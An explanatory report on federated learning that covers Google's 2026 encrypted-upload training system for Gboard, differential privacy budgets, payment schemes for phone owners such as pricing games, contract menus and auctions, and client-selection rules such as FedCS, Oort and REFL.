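Making the job smaller helps more phones take part. Meta did this for collecting statistics, a simpler task than training. *Federated Analytics in Practice* (Srinivas, Cormode and colleagues, 2024) describes the system, in which each phone sends a single encrypted report per query. The job runs at most twice a day and stops after ten seconds. Meta chose this design partly to include as many types of phone as possible, and tested it on nearly 100 million Android phones.

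### Google's change from training to uploading

In September 2026, Daly and colleagues at Google reported that the older system had missed most of the available phones while training a Japanese language model for Gboard. Over 38 days, 35.5 million phones were available at some point, but only 8.5 million (24%) contributed to the model. Another 20.5 million never received any work, and 6.5 million received work at least once but never finished it.

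Part of the shortfall was unavoidable at this scale of training. The system ran 3,000 rounds with 6,500 phones each, which makes 19.5 million places. Even if no phone had taken part twice, 16 million of the available phones would have been left out. The actual number was 27 million, because some phones took part repeatedly. The 8.5 million phones that contributed filled an average of 2.3 places each. Phones that were often available, or available when few others were, had the best chance of selection.

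The new system separates collecting the data from training on it:

1. The phone picks out the data that the training task needs.
2. It fetches an encryption key from a key service that runs in trusted execution environments. With the key comes an access policy, which names the exact programs that may process the data. The phone checks that the policy and the key service's software both appear in a public log.
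3. The phone encrypts the data, ties it to the policy and uploads it. Its part in the training is now over.
4. When enough uploads have arrived, Google starts the training program in trusted execution environments on its own servers. The key service gives the decryption keys only to programs that the policy allows.
5. One protected machine runs the program and divides the heavy computation among others. Training still proceeds in rounds, but each cohort now consists of stored uploads, and the program adds the noise that differential privacy requires.
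6. Only the resulting model leaves the protected machines. Google's engineers cannot read the uploads, as long as the hardware works as intended.

The keys expire after a set time, such as 30 days, so Google has to balance waiting for more uploads against leaving enough time for training.

With the new system, Google collected 17.8 million uploads for the Japanese model in about six days and used all of them. That is twice as many contributors as before, in less than a sixth of the time. The training again had 3,000 rounds of 6,500 uploads each, so Google used most uploads once and a few twice. Interruptions hardly mattered any more, because preparing an upload is much less work for a phone than training a model.

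### More privacy from the same phones

Stored uploads also reduce the noise needed for differential privacy. The amount depends on how often one phone's data enters the training and how many rounds pass in between. In the older system, a phone could train again after six days, and Google had little control over when it did. The new program can use the stored uploads in turn.

For an English model trained for 5,000 rounds, this reduced the most times any one phone took part from eight to three. The shortest gap between two rounds with the same phone rose from 561 rounds to 1,822. The new system could therefore give the same privacy guarantee with little more than half the noise.

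Daly and colleagues then compared English models from the new system with Gboard's production model in a live test, with 3.5 million phones in each arm. They measured the privacy budget in zCDP, an alternative to ε where a smaller number also means more privacy. The best new model's budget was 0.215, compared with 0.641 for the production model. People typed about as fast as with the production model and changed Gboard's suggestions about as often. Training took three weeks instead of two months.

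A standard formula converts these budgets to an ε of about 4.7 and 8.3, allowing a one-in-ten-billion chance of failure. Including one phone's data could then make an outcome at most about 110 times as likely, compared with about 4,100 times for the older model. This is a large improvement, but 110 is still a loose limit. Outsiders can also inspect the program that adds the noise, which they could not do on Google's older servers.

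The live test shows that Google could strengthen privacy and speed up training without making the keyboard worse. The test gave no evidence that wider participation improved the keyboard, and overall typing speed cannot be used to tell whether suggestions improved for the people whose phones the older system missed.

### What the phone's owner gives up

Under the new system, an owner's phone does one short job instead of computing for minutes, sometimes on several occasions. The system also avoids wasted work, which Abdelmoniem and colleagues argue discourages people from taking part. That is plausible for volunteers who watch their batteries, but less so for Gboard users, most of whom probably never notice the training.

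Slow phones benefit most. Under the older system, a willing owner with a slow phone might never get a result accepted, so neither goodwill nor a reward would have helped. Now the phone only has to stay available long enough to upload its result. Phones available at unpopular hours are no longer especially valuable to the server, because it can use a night-time upload at noon. If a company ever paid phone owners, it would have less reason to pay extra for fast hardware or convenient hours.

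In return, the owner has to accept that encrypted training data leaves the phone, not just changes to the model. For a keyboard, this data can include what the owner has typed. The program that reads the data is now open to inspection, but if the protection failed, it would expose more than if the phone had sent only model changes.

Such a failure is possible, since researchers still find side channels in this hardware. Daly and colleagues acknowledge in one sentence of their 2026 paper that the hardware has known limitations affecting its security. Owners can still opt out, but those who were happy to take part because their text stayed on the phone would have to learn of the change and then find the setting.

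Meta's system, Papaya, needs several minutes of the phone's time and leaves the raw data on the phone, while Google's needs very little time but requires the owner to put much more trust in a chip. Some owners would reasonably prefer Papaya, especially if they have a fast phone that charges every night.

### What better design has not removed

Both of Google's systems count a phone as available only if it is on wi-fi, plugged in and sufficiently charged. The 35.5 million phones in the Japanese figures had all met these conditions at least once, so the count leaves out people who never have wi-fi, and the new system still excludes them. A short upload uses far less power than training, so Google might be able to relax the charging rule, but it has not reported doing so.

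Other phones have nothing to send because they hold no eligible data. This was true of the vast majority of phones that were available but had not uploaded when training began. Changing the system cannot solve this problem, because a phone on which nobody types Japanese has no useful Japanese text.

Google has also not yet used the new system to train models larger than phones can handle. Its models have had up to 10 million parameters, and in 2024 Daly and colleagues put the practical limit for training on phones at about 10 to 20 million. Moving the work to servers should eventually allow larger models, but much larger ones may need graphics processors inside the protected machines and faster links between them. Google also tried only one training configuration per model, so tuning could improve the results.

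### Why institutions rarely have this problem

A hospital's server can train at any hour, while a phone may have to wait until its owner is asleep. Institutions often have reliable machines and plenty of resources, according to *Analyzing the Impact of Participant Failures in Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (2025). Failures still happen, and each one matters more. Google could invite 130 phones to get 100 results because any phone could replace another, but a consortium of ten hospitals has no spares, and if one drops out, training loses its patients' data.

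Institutions are slow more often because of a decision than because of a weak processor. A hospital may hold back computing power because it is expensive, as in Tang and Wong's model, and faster software would not change that.

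## Do phone owners need to be paid, and how would payment work?

Google trains Gboard's models on people's phones without paying them. Yang and colleagues put the keyboard's installs at over a billion in 2018, so even a single payment of one cent per install would have cost more than $10 million. The owners get a better keyboard in return. Zeng, Zeng and colleagues (2021) write in *A Comprehensive Survey of Incentive Mechanism for Federated Learning* that people also contribute to Apple's QuickType keyboard and "Hey Siri" to improve their own experience.

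Owners can stop Google from using their typing data, and *A Survey on Federated Learning Systems* (2019) suggests that those who agree may get more accurate predictions. But if Google sends the improved model to every phone, people who opt out get it too, so the better predictions don't reward taking part.

Huang and colleagues doubt that keyboard training raises an incentive problem at all. They also doubt that phone owners behave like the players in a game-theoretic model. They think game theory suits institutions better, because a company can study an offer and work out its best reply, while phone owners tend to be short-sighted and have limited time and ability for such calculations. According to the 2021 survey by Zeng and colleagues, however, most incentive schemes were for devices and only a few for institutions.

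Phone owners do not always need to be paid, since millions of phones already train Google's models for free. Many of these schemes nonetheless start from the claim that self-interested owners will not train without payment, which is more plausible when the owner has no use for the model. *Incentive Mechanism Design for Unbiased Federated Learning with Randomized Client Participation* (Luo, Feng and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a company whose customers have no interest in the commercial model they train. A popular app can also switch training on by default, while a new company or a research project first has to persuade people to install its software.

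### What taking part costs the owner

The electricity a phone uses for training costs its owner almost nothing. For *FLaaS* (2022), a system that lets several apps on a phone train models together, researchers paid 144 people in five EU countries to take part in a field study that ran for over a month. One training task used 30 to 57 milliampere-hours, or about 1% of a typical phone battery. At a battery voltage of 3.85 volts and a price of 30 cents per kilowatt-hour, a thousand such tasks would cost the owner between 3 and 7 cents.

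Most participants didn't notice the training either. They reported no change in battery life in 73.7% of survey responses, and no change in the phone's performance in 90.8%. But they had agreed to join for money, and anyone with a failing battery had good reason to stay out. FLeet, a system that updates models almost immediately, uses even less power. EPFL EcoCloud's *New research presents first online FL system* (2021) reports that it used 0.036% of the battery per day.

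Privacy is harder to price. Hu and Gong (2020), in *Trading Data For Learning*, propose that the server compensate owners for what their updates may reveal and choose the users most likely to supply reliable data. They tested the idea only in simulations. A simulation can show how owners with an assumed privacy cost would respond to an offer, but nobody knows whether the cost to a real keyboard user is a cent or a hundred dollars. It probably differs far more between owners than electricity use does. Google's 2026 system, in which phones only upload encrypted data, would reduce the computing cost further, but the privacy cost would still be unknown.

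### Would owners agree if somebody asked?

There is little direct evidence on whether phone owners need to be paid. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) listed as open questions whether ordinary users could understand the benefits and limits of a federated system, and whether it might give them a false sense of privacy. *Caring Without Sharing* (2022), which proposes using federated learning on data from residents' phones to study cities, still found that little was known about how users would see federated systems.

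Research on phone-based surveys gives some indirect evidence. NIMLAS (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers varied the features of a hypothetical study and asked people whether they would download its app. People were more willing if they controlled the data collection and could review their data before sending it. They also preferred unconditional incentives, which people receive whether or not they take part, to conditional ones.

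Federated learning does poorly on two of these points. An owner can't usefully review several million changes to a model's parameters, and the payment schemes designed for it are conditional, because they pay for work done. However, people were answering questions about an imaginary research app, and they might behave differently when a familiar app asks for permission to train.

Some projects have paid people or given them equipment. *FedTherapist* (2023), a study of mental health monitoring with federated learning, paid $72 per person for ten days of phone data. Geng, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Demo*, describe giving 100 smartwatches to volunteers at Duke Kunshan University in China for an app that ran tasks such as sleep tracking and personal recommendations.

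These were research projects, like the *FLaaS* trial, and recruited small groups of people who knew they were joining a study. People will evidently take part for $72, but the study did not test whether they would have accepted $5. At the same rate, paying for 10 million phones would cost $720 million. A company paying on that scale would need a way to decide which phones to pay more for, and researchers have proposed three main designs.

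### Setting a price for each phone

Luo and colleagues model payment as a Stackelberg game. The server announces a price $P$ for each client, and the client then chooses $q$, the probability that it takes part in a given round. The client earns $Pq$ and has a cost of $cq^2$, where $c$ is larger for clients that find training more burdensome. Because $q$ is squared, each equal increase in participation adds more cost than the one before. For example, a phone might train at night with little inconvenience to its owner, but training during the day as well would cause more.

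The client's profit, $Pq - cq^2$, is highest when

$$q = \frac{P}{2c}.$$

The server must therefore offer a price of 1 to get a client with $c = 1$ to take part in half the rounds, so the server pays 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 per round on average. A client with $c = 4$ needs a price of 4 to take part as often, which raises the average payment to 4 × 0.5 = 2 per round.

A server on a tight budget might hire only the cheap clients. Luo and colleagues object that earlier schemes did roughly this, by recruiting a fixed group, and so trained a model that was biased towards that group's data. They want every client to take part at least occasionally, and they correct for the unequal participation when the server averages the results:

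$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{a_k}{q_k}\left(w_{t+1}^k - w_t\right).$$

Here $a_k$ is client $k$'s share of all the data, and the other symbols mean the same as in federated averaging. A client that has 10% of the data and takes part in half the rounds gets a weight of 20% in those rounds and zero in the others, so its average weight equals its 10% share of the data, as it should.

The correction removes the bias but adds noise, because a client that rarely appears has a large effect when it does. Luo and colleagues prove a limit on the error after $R$ rounds:

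$$\text{error} \le \frac{1}{R}\left(\alpha \sum_k \frac{(1-q_k)\,a_k^2 G_k^2}{q_k} + \beta\right).$$

The error is the gap between the model's expected loss and the lowest loss any model of that kind could reach. $G_k$ measures how strongly client $k$'s data can push the model in one step, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that depend on the task. The factor $(1-q)/q$ is 1 for a client that joins half the rounds, 9 for one that joins a tenth of them, and 99 for one that joins a hundredth. (The proof covers only models whose loss has a single lowest point, which excludes neural networks such as those in a keyboard.)

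This is why the server offers more to clients with higher costs. Suppose it can spend 1.29 per round on two clients, one with $c = 1$ and the other with $c = 4$. They have equal amounts of similar data, and neither cares about the model itself. The table compares a single price with the best pair of separate prices.

| | One price | Separate prices |
|---|---|---|
| Price offered to the cheap client | 1.44 | 1.00 |
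| Price offered to the costly client | 1.44 | 2.52 |
| Participation level of the cheap client | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Participation level of the costly client | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| Sum of $(1-q)/q$ | 4.95 | 3.17 |

When both clients receive the same price, the higher-cost client seldom takes part, and the large weight on its updates makes the model noisier. Offering each client its own price gets the higher-cost client to take part more often and reduces the noise by about a third for the same total spending. It still takes part less often than the lower-cost client.

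### Why some clients would pay the server

Clients may also care about the trained model, a motive that Luo and colleagues call intrinsic value. Such a client would do some training unpaid. If it cares enough, the server can even charge it a fee, which reduces its participation somewhat, and use the money to pay others. For example, suppose a client with $c = 1$ in the same payment model values accuracy enough to take part in half the rounds unpaid. A fee of 0.76 per unit of participation would reduce its participation to 40% of rounds and bring in about 0.3 per round.

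The idea makes sense for a clinic that badly needs a better model, but the result depends on a formula in which the limit on the error grows towards infinity as a client's participation falls towards zero. Under that formula, leaving is never worthwhile for a client that badly wants a good model. In practice, however, a client could drop out, let the others finish the training and use a model that is slightly worse for its own data.

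Having many clients also removes most of this motive. A client's effect on the error is proportional to the square of its share of the data. That square is 1/1,600 with 40 equal clients and one in 100 trillion with 10 million phones, so a phone owner would have to value a lower error roughly 60 billion times as much to have the same reason to train. Payment therefore has to provide nearly all of the incentive for phone owners.

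### Forty small computers

Luo and colleagues tested their pricing scheme on 40 Raspberry Pis, with a laptop as the server. They compared it with a uniform price and with prices proportional to the amount of data. The table gives the time each scheme took to reach a target accuracy.

| Data | Luo and colleagues' prices | Prices by amount of data | Uniform price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial data | 668 s | 759 s | 871 s |
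| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 411 s | 1,096 s | 1,767 s |
| Handwritten letters (EMNIST) | 1,412 s | 1,766 s | 2,645 s |

The main reported result is a 69% time saving over uniform pricing on MNIST, but the times in the table work out to 77%, and a second comparison, based on the model's loss, gives 53%. The 69% may be a mix-up with the target accuracy, which was also 69%. The saving on the artificial data was only 23%, so the benefit depends heavily on the task.

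In the same experiments, when the researchers set clients' interest in the model to zero, none paid the server, and at the highest average interest, 5 of the 40 did. The computers actually trained the model, but the researchers drew the costs and interests at random and calculated each simulated owner's response from the formula. They also assumed that every client could join every round, whereas a phone whose owner is never on wi-fi can't participate however much the owner is paid.

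This design assumes that the server has every client's true cost. With phones, it would have to rely on owners to report their costs, and they would have a strong reason to exaggerate. An owner with $c = 1$ who takes part in half the rounds is paid 0.5 and bears a cost of 0.25, for a profit of 0.25. By claiming $c = 4$, the owner would be paid 2.0 for the same work and make a profit of 1.75, seven times as much. Luo and colleagues suggest that a version in which the server has only the likely range of costs could deal with this, though the calculations would be more complicated.

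Differential privacy caps the size of updates, which can shrink the ones that the correction has enlarged and bring back some of the bias.

### Letting owners choose from a menu

A server that can't observe phone owners' costs can offer several contracts and let each owner pick one. *Incentive Design for Efficient Federated Learning in Mobile Networks* (Kang, Xiong and colleagues, 2019) applies this idea to data quality. Each contract pairs a computing speed with a reward. The server doesn't know which phones have good data, but it knows from earlier tasks how common each level of quality is.

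In their model, a phone with better data needs fewer passes over it to reach a given accuracy, so it uses less energy. Leaving out the fixed cost of sending the result, a phone with data quality $\theta$ that computes at speed $f$ bears a cost proportional to $f^2/\theta$. Take two types of phone, with $\theta = 1$ and $\theta = 2$, and two contracts:

| | Contract A: speed 1, reward 1.0 | Contract B: speed 2, reward 2.6 |
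|---|---|---|
| Profit with poor data ($\theta = 1$) | 1.0 − 1.0 = 0 | 2.6 − 4.0 = −1.4 |
| Profit with good data ($\theta = 2$) | 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 2.6 − 2.0 = 0.6 |

Owners with good data choose B and owners with poor data choose A, so the choice reveals the data quality that the server could not observe. The menu is individually rational because no owner makes a loss, and incentive compatible because no owner does better with a contract meant for another type.

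The server has to pay extra because it can't tell which phones have good data. If it could, it would only need to offer their owners a reward of 2.0 under contract B, enough to cover their cost. But since it can't, those owners could choose contract A instead and make a profit of 0.5, so B has to pay more than 2.5.

This design scales well because a menu has one contract per type, however many phones there are. Kang and colleagues also show that the server only needs to compare each type with the one just below it, so ten types require nine comparisons. In some pricing games with hidden information, by contrast, the server has to check that no client would gain by posing as any other. Zeng and colleagues note in their 2021 survey that this adds $N(N-1)$ conditions for $N$ clients, which is 90 for ten clients and about 100 trillion for 10 million.

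The menu works because good data reduce the resources needed for training, and Kang and colleagues assume that phones are otherwise alike. This is its weak point, because real phones differ in computing speed by a factor of ten or more. A new phone with worthless data could easily fulfill contract B and collect the higher reward, while an old phone with excellent data would choose A, so the menu would sort phones by hardware instead of data quality. Researchers have since proposed contracts that cover several characteristics at once, but each characteristic makes the menu longer and harder for an owner to understand.

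Kang and colleagues tested their menu in a simulation with 100 data owners, divided equally into ten types. In the four types they plotted, owners earned most from the contract designed for their type. The server also made more profit than under Stackelberg pricing. The researchers attribute this to the server being the only buyer, which lets it limit the owners' options and keep more of the gain. But owners who feel badly treated may uninstall the app, an option the simulation doesn't include.

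### Taking bids every round

In an auction, owners propose the price. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *FMore*, designed one for devices at the edge of a network, such as laptops, home gateways and sensors. Each round begins like this:

1. The server announces a rule for scoring bids, which puts a value on resources such as data, bandwidth and computing power, then subtracts the asking price.
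2. Each device decides what to offer and what to ask for it, and sends a sealed bid.
3. The server picks the bids with the highest scores and pays the winners what they asked. They train as usual.

In an example with five devices, the server scores each one on its data and bandwidth. It converts both to a scale from 0 to 1, takes half of the lower value and subtracts the device's asking price. Because only the lower value counts, extra data doesn't raise the score if the connection is too slow to match.

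| Device | Samples | Bandwidth (megabits) | Asking price | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4,000 | 85 | 0.20 | 0.175 |
| B | 3,000 | 35 | 0.10 | 0.058 |
| C | 3,500 | 75 | 0.18 | 0.133 |
| D | 5,000 | 85 | 0.20 | 0.221 |
| E | 5,000 | 100 | 0.20 | 0.300 |

The server picks three devices, E, D and A, and pays each 0.20. (*FMore* prints the winners' scores as their payments, which appears to be a mistake.) B asks for the lowest payment but loses because it offers too little bandwidth. In the next round, C offers more resources at a lower price and replaces D. E raises its price to 0.30 and still wins because no other device can match its resources.

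Bidders don't have to reveal their costs, but competition keeps their prices down. Zeng and colleagues prove that a device's expected profit falls as the number of bidders rises. In the simplest case, with one place to fill and costs spread evenly between 0 and 1, their formula gives a best bid of

$$p = c + \frac{1-c}{N}$$

for a device with cost $c$ among $N$ bidders. If $c$ is 0.2, the device should ask for 0.36 against four rivals but only 0.208 against 99. A crowd of phones therefore helps the buyer, provided that the bidders are really separate people.

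To calculate such a bid, a device needs the distribution of its rivals' costs, which *FMore* assumes it learns from past auctions. The server also needs a bid from every candidate in every round. With 10 million phones and 2,000 rounds, that is 20 billion bids, nearly all of them unsuccessful. A server could instead invite bids from a random sample or hold one auction for the whole project, but phones are often available for only a few minutes, and little can be guaranteed in advance.

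Another drawback of always choosing the best bids is that the same well-equipped devices can win every time. For settings where each device has little data, Zeng and colleagues have the server go down the ranking and accept each device with a set probability until it has enough devices. In their simulations of such settings, this improved the model by giving it more varied data, though training slowed down if the probability was too low.

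In the simulations, the server chose 20 of 100 devices per round. The auction needed 51.3% fewer rounds on average than random selection. The researchers then ran the auction on 31 desktop-class computers connected by cable. After 20 rounds of training on small photographs, the model was right 59.9% of the time, a relative improvement of 44.9% over random selection, and training took 38.4% less time.

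These comparisons don't show that the auction was worth paying for. The random server selected machines without regard to their data or computing power, while the auction favoured machines with more of both. A server that could see those resources could have chosen the same machines without paying anyone. The experiments mainly measure the value of better selection, and they don't show how many more people would join because of the payments.

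### One person posing as a thousand phones

Paying for participation gives people a reason to fake phones. Suppose a server offers a price of 1 per unit of participation, as in the first example. An honest owner with $c = 1$ takes part in half the rounds and keeps 0.25 after costs. A fraudster whose program poses as 1,000 phones and returns random numbers has almost no costs, so they enter every fake phone in every round and collect 1,000. Secure aggregation makes this fraud hard to detect because the server can't see individual updates.

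All three designs are vulnerable to people who create many accounts. Kang and colleagues rely on a blacklist for devices that misbehave, as do Zeng and colleagues. A blacklist can deter a hospital, which has only one identity and needs to keep it, but it does little against someone who can create a thousand new accounts in an afternoon when the server keeps no lasting identifiers for its clients.

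*FMore* states that it does not address false names or collusion between bidders, and it assumes that devices deliver what they promise. Its proof that bidders can't gain by lying covers only devices that understate their resources. It is more tempting to overstate them, such as by claiming 5,000 samples while holding 50, and only the assumption of honesty rules that out. A bidder using false names could also fill most of the places and remove the competition that was supposed to keep prices low.

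A server can require cryptographic proof that it is dealing with a genuine phone running the genuine app. Google's system had such a check by 2019, when no money was at stake. With this check in place, a cheat has to buy real phones. At 10 cents per project, a $30 second-hand phone would need 300 projects to pay for itself. At the $72 that *FedTherapist* paid, it would make a profit on the first project. So payments large enough to attract owners would also attract cheats.

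Even a genuine phone may not hold the data that the server is paying for. *FedTherapist* recruited people online and couldn't confirm that they had installed the app on their main phones. It excluded three participants whose phones, possibly spares, had not moved in ten days. It could identify them because it collected movement data. A server that receives only the sum of many updates couldn't have identified these participants and would have paid them.

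### Payments too small to notice

Each design also expects owners to respond to small price differences by choosing an exact participation level, comparing contracts or working out a new bid each round. A $1 million budget spread across 10 million phones would pay 10 cents per phone. If an owner's time is worth $15 an hour, a minute spent on an offer is worth 25 cents, so many owners would sensibly ignore the offer or accept it without reading.

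An app could measure battery use and estimate the owner's electricity cost to a fraction of a cent, but it couldn't measure how much the owner minds the loss of privacy. The owner would have to enter that, perhaps by setting the lowest payment they would accept. Most people don't change default settings, so the company that chose the default would be setting the price for most owners.

Transferring the money can cost more than the work is worth. If each transaction costs 5 cents, sending an owner the price of the electricity used in one *FLaaS* training task would cost roughly a thousand times the amount sent. A company could let small amounts build up, pay in app credit, or hold a prize draw. With the same $1 million, it could give $100 each to 10,000 randomly chosen participants and pay only $500 in transaction costs. A draw would still need protection against false identities, since each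 extra phone would add another chance to win.

A simpler option is to recruit a smaller group and pay each member a flat fee, as *FedTherapist* did. Each owner then has only one offer to consider, and the fee is large enough to make it worth reading. The organiser can also check identities, a safeguard missing from open training projects that pay digital tokens to anyone who joins. At $72 each, $1 million would pay for almost 14,000 people, enough to fill a cohort of 1,000 more than 13 times.

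However, each phone in a small group has to train much more often. A project with 2,000 rounds of 1,000 phones has 2 million places to fill, so each of the 14,000 members would take part about 144 times. In the latest English model for Gboard, Google's keyboard, no phone's data entered the training more than three times. This repetition would give the paid volunteers either a less accurate model or a much weaker privacy guarantee than people who use Gboard for free.

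## Which devices should train, and how does selection change incentives?

Ten hospitals can all train in every round, but a company with millions of phones uses only a few hundred or a few thousand at a time, so it leaves out nearly every available phone.

The server could have more devices train in each round, but the benefit shrinks quickly. Averaging 1,000 updates gives a steadier result than averaging 100, but the model still changes only once per round, and a larger cohort is more likely to include a very slow phone. In *Oort*, Lai, Zhu and colleagues (2020) found diminishing returns from larger cohorts in simulations. Abdelmoniem and colleagues simulated SAFA, a system in which every available device trains and the round ends once a set share has reported. About 80% of the devices' computing time went into updates that the server never used.

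So the server has to choose, and it can do so by speed, by data or by availability. Two invented phones show how much the choice of rule matters:

| | Fast phone | Slow phone |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 100 common examples | 100 rare examples |
| Model's loss on each example | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Time to train and report | 1 minute | 5 minutes |
| Chance of being available in the next round | 90% | 30% |

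Loss measures how wrong the model's predictions are. It is high on the slow phone because the model was trained on little data like that phone's.

### Choosing at random

Random selection gives every available phone the same chance of being chosen. According to *EvoCSFL* (2026), this is fair and adds no overhead, but it ignores differences in data and hardware.

The selection is fair only among available phones. The slow phone is available a third as often as the fast one, so it gets a third as many invitations.

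*VARS-FL* (2026) objects that when a server picks 10 of 100 clients, a client with rare but important data has only a 10% chance of joining each round. This matters most when the cohort is small. If 1% of phones hold a rare kind of data, a cohort of 10 will include none of those phones in about nine rounds out of ten, while a cohort of 1,000 will include about ten of them on average.

### Choosing whoever can meet the deadline

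FedCS, an early alternative, selects for speed. Nishio and Yonetani (2018), in *Client Selection for Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Resources in Mobile Edge*, designed it for phones that share a cellular network. Each round begins like this:

1. The server asks a random group of devices about their connection, computing power and amount of data.
2. It estimates how long each would take to train and upload.
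3. It keeps adding the device that would lengthen the round least, until no more fit before the deadline.

Only the chosen devices then train, so those that would miss the deadline don't waste their batteries. In a simulation with 1,000 devices and three-minute rounds, the server received 7.7 updates per round on average, compared with 3.3 when it chose devices at random under the same deadline. The model reached 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, in 132.7 minutes instead of 209.2.

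With a three-minute deadline, FedCS would accept the fast phone and never the slow one. If most phones with rare data are slow, the model learns almost nothing from that data. *A Comprehensive Survey On Client Selections in Federated Learning* (2023) also warns that devices with better hardware may not hold representative data. Nishio and Yonetani's experiment could not reveal this bias, because they assigned photographs to devices without regard to speed.

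In their setup, the rule also favoured devices with less data to contribute, because training time was proportional to the amount of data. A device with 1,000 photographs took ten times as long as an equally powerful device with 100.

### Weighing loss against speed

Oort, the system of Lai and colleagues, gives each device a score that combines the usefulness of its data with its speed:

$$\text{score} = n\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\ell_j^2}\;\times\left(\frac{T}{t}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

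Here $n$ is the number of examples on the device, $\ell_j$ is the model's loss on example $j$, $t$ is the time the device needs, and $T$ is the preferred length of a round. The last factor applies only to devices slower than $T$, and the researchers set $\alpha$ to 2. The formula uses loss to estimate usefulness because examples the model gets badly wrong tend to change the model most.

If $T$ is two minutes, the fast phone scores 100 × 0.5 = 50. The slow phone starts with 100 × 2.0 = 200, but the penalty of (2/5)² reduces this to 32, so the fast phone ranks higher. If $T$ is three minutes, the slow phone scores 72 and ranks higher.

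Oort makes this kind of change during training. When recent cohorts have yielded less total loss than earlier ones, it lengthens $T$ to include slower devices with more useful training data. Without this adjustment, final accuracy was 2.4% to 3.1% worse.

The server receives a device's loss only after the device has trained. Oort therefore reserves a share of places for untried devices, starting at 90% and eventually falling to about 20%. Among these, it favours those estimated to be fast, so a slow phone with useful data may never be selected.

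In simulations, Oort reached a target accuracy 1.2 to 14.1 times as fast as random selection, with the smallest gains on a speech task with 2,618 clients. The task closest in scale to a real phone population used comments from 1.66 million Reddit users. Training on it was 7.3 to 8.4 times as fast, mainly because Oort picked fast devices, which shortened each round. The number of rounds fell only by a factor of 1.3 to 1.5.

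One reason may be that the server has so little information about each device. With 100 places per round, even 1,000 rounds would give it loss values for at most 6% of the Reddit users. The server also has to keep a record of each device between rounds, which it cannot do without lasting client identifiers.

Lai and colleagues also tested a version that gives some weight to using all devices equally. The table shows results for an image task.

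| Selection rule | Hours to target accuracy | Final accuracy | Variance in rounds per device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 36.3 | 57.3% | 0.39 |
| Oort | 5.8 | 64.2% | 6.52 |
| Oort, half the weight on equal use | 13.1 | 59.7% | 2.03 |
| Oort, all the weight on equal use | 30.1 | 57.2% | 0.31 |

The half-and-half version lost much of the gain but was still nearly three times as fast as random selection. These are overall accuracies, so they could hide poor results for owners whose devices Oort rarely chose.

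### Choosing phones that may soon disappear

In REFL, a system by Abdelmoniem and colleagues, each phone uses its charging history to estimate how likely it is to be available in the next round. The server gives priority to the phones least likely to be available, and a phone that has taken part must then sit out several rounds (five in the experiments).

REFL would select the slow phone first only because it is less likely to be available (a 30% chance, against 90% for the faster phone). An old phone that sits on its charger all day would rank last, even if its data were very unusual.

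Like Meta's Papaya, REFL also accepts late updates but gives them less weight. An update that arrives $\tau$ rounds late gets the weight

$$w = \frac{0.65}{\tau+1} + 0.35\left(1-e^{-\Lambda/\Lambda_{\max}}\right),$$

compared with 1 for a punctual update. $\Lambda$ measures how far the late update differs from the average of the punctual ones, and $\Lambda_{\max}$ is the largest such difference in the round. One round late, an ordinary update gets a weight of about 0.33 and the most unusual one about 0.55. This protects rare data, but the server has to see each late update separately, which ordinary secure aggregation prevents.

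In simulations, REFL produced better models than existing systems with as little as half the computing and communication time. The researchers assumed that 90% of the availability forecasts would be right. They tested the forecasting method on 137 devices with long charging records, whose availability is probably easier to predict than a typical phone's.

They also compared Oort with random selection on a speech task. Oort did better with the benchmark's standard division of the data, in which most of the words appeared on more than 40% of devices. When each device held only about a tenth of the words, random selection gave the more accurate model. Oort's advantage may therefore not hold for phones whose data differ widely.

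Under Google's 2026 upload system, differences in training speed between phones no longer matter, but the server still has to decide how often to use each upload.

### What newer selection rules add

Recent proposals try to find useful data. *VARS-FL* measures how much each client's contribution lowers the model's loss on test examples held by the server, because a client's high loss may mean only that its data are unlike everyone else's, not that they would improve the shared model. *FedLECC* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Giunta and colleagues, 2026) groups devices with similar data and then favours the groups and devices with high loss. This spreads selection across different kinds of data, but the server needs some description of what each device holds.

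Halleryd, Sinaei and colleagues (2026) show in *Diversity-Aware Client Selection for Communication Efficient Federated Learning* that selecting clients by loss can be unpredictable. They simulated 20 clients and tested power-of-choice, a rule that draws ten candidates at random, giving those with more data a better chance, and then uses the three with the highest loss.

On handwritten digits, the rule almost never chose certain clients after the first rounds. Two of them held only four or five of the ten digits, so their data was easier to learn and their loss stayed low. On a harder task with 50 kinds of photographs, the three clients with the least data were among those the same rule chose most often.

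Choosing three clients instead of all 20 cut the data sent to the server by a factor of about 6.5. Accuracy fell from 95.0% to 91.8% on the digits and from 59.8% to 53.2% on the photographs. Halleryd and colleagues did not test random selection, saying that its results vary from run to run. But they could have averaged several runs, and power-of-choice also draws its candidates at random. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether the rule was worth using.

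*Distribution-Controlled Client Selection to Improve Federated Learning Strategies* (2025) compares its rule, which adds clients to improve the mix of data, with adding clients at random. Federated averaging gained more from the rule than the two other training methods in the study did.

### How selection changes what owners earn

When a server pays for training, its selection rule also determines who gets paid. Suppose it pays 1 cent for each completed round. The fast phone earns 60 cents per hour of training, and the slow phone earns 12. With a three-minute deadline, the slow phone earns nothing, even if its owner is just as willing to help. Paying by the minute would instead give the slow phone more per round, which would give owners a reason to slow their phones down.

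A small chance of selection also raises the payment needed to attract owners. A project with 10 million phones and 2,000 rounds of 1,000 phones each has 2 million places, an average of 0.2 per phone. If owners value the time it takes to read the offer at 25 cents, the project must pay $1.25 for each round a phone completes just to make reading it worthwhile, or $2.5 million in total.

That calculation assumes every phone is equally likely to be chosen. If half the phones are fast and are five times as likely to be chosen as the slow ones, the owner of a fast phone can expect 42 cents and the owner of a slow one only 8. Owners of slow phones would then sensibly ignore the offer. The server could not easily undo this bias by changing its selection rule later, because those phones would never have signed up.

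Shi, Yu and Leung (2021) also warn, in *Towards Fairness-Aware Federated Learning*, that selection rules such as FedCS leave weaker clients without rewards, leading them to drop out. Some schemes in their survey guarantee each client a minimum participation rate, which improved final accuracy but slowed training.

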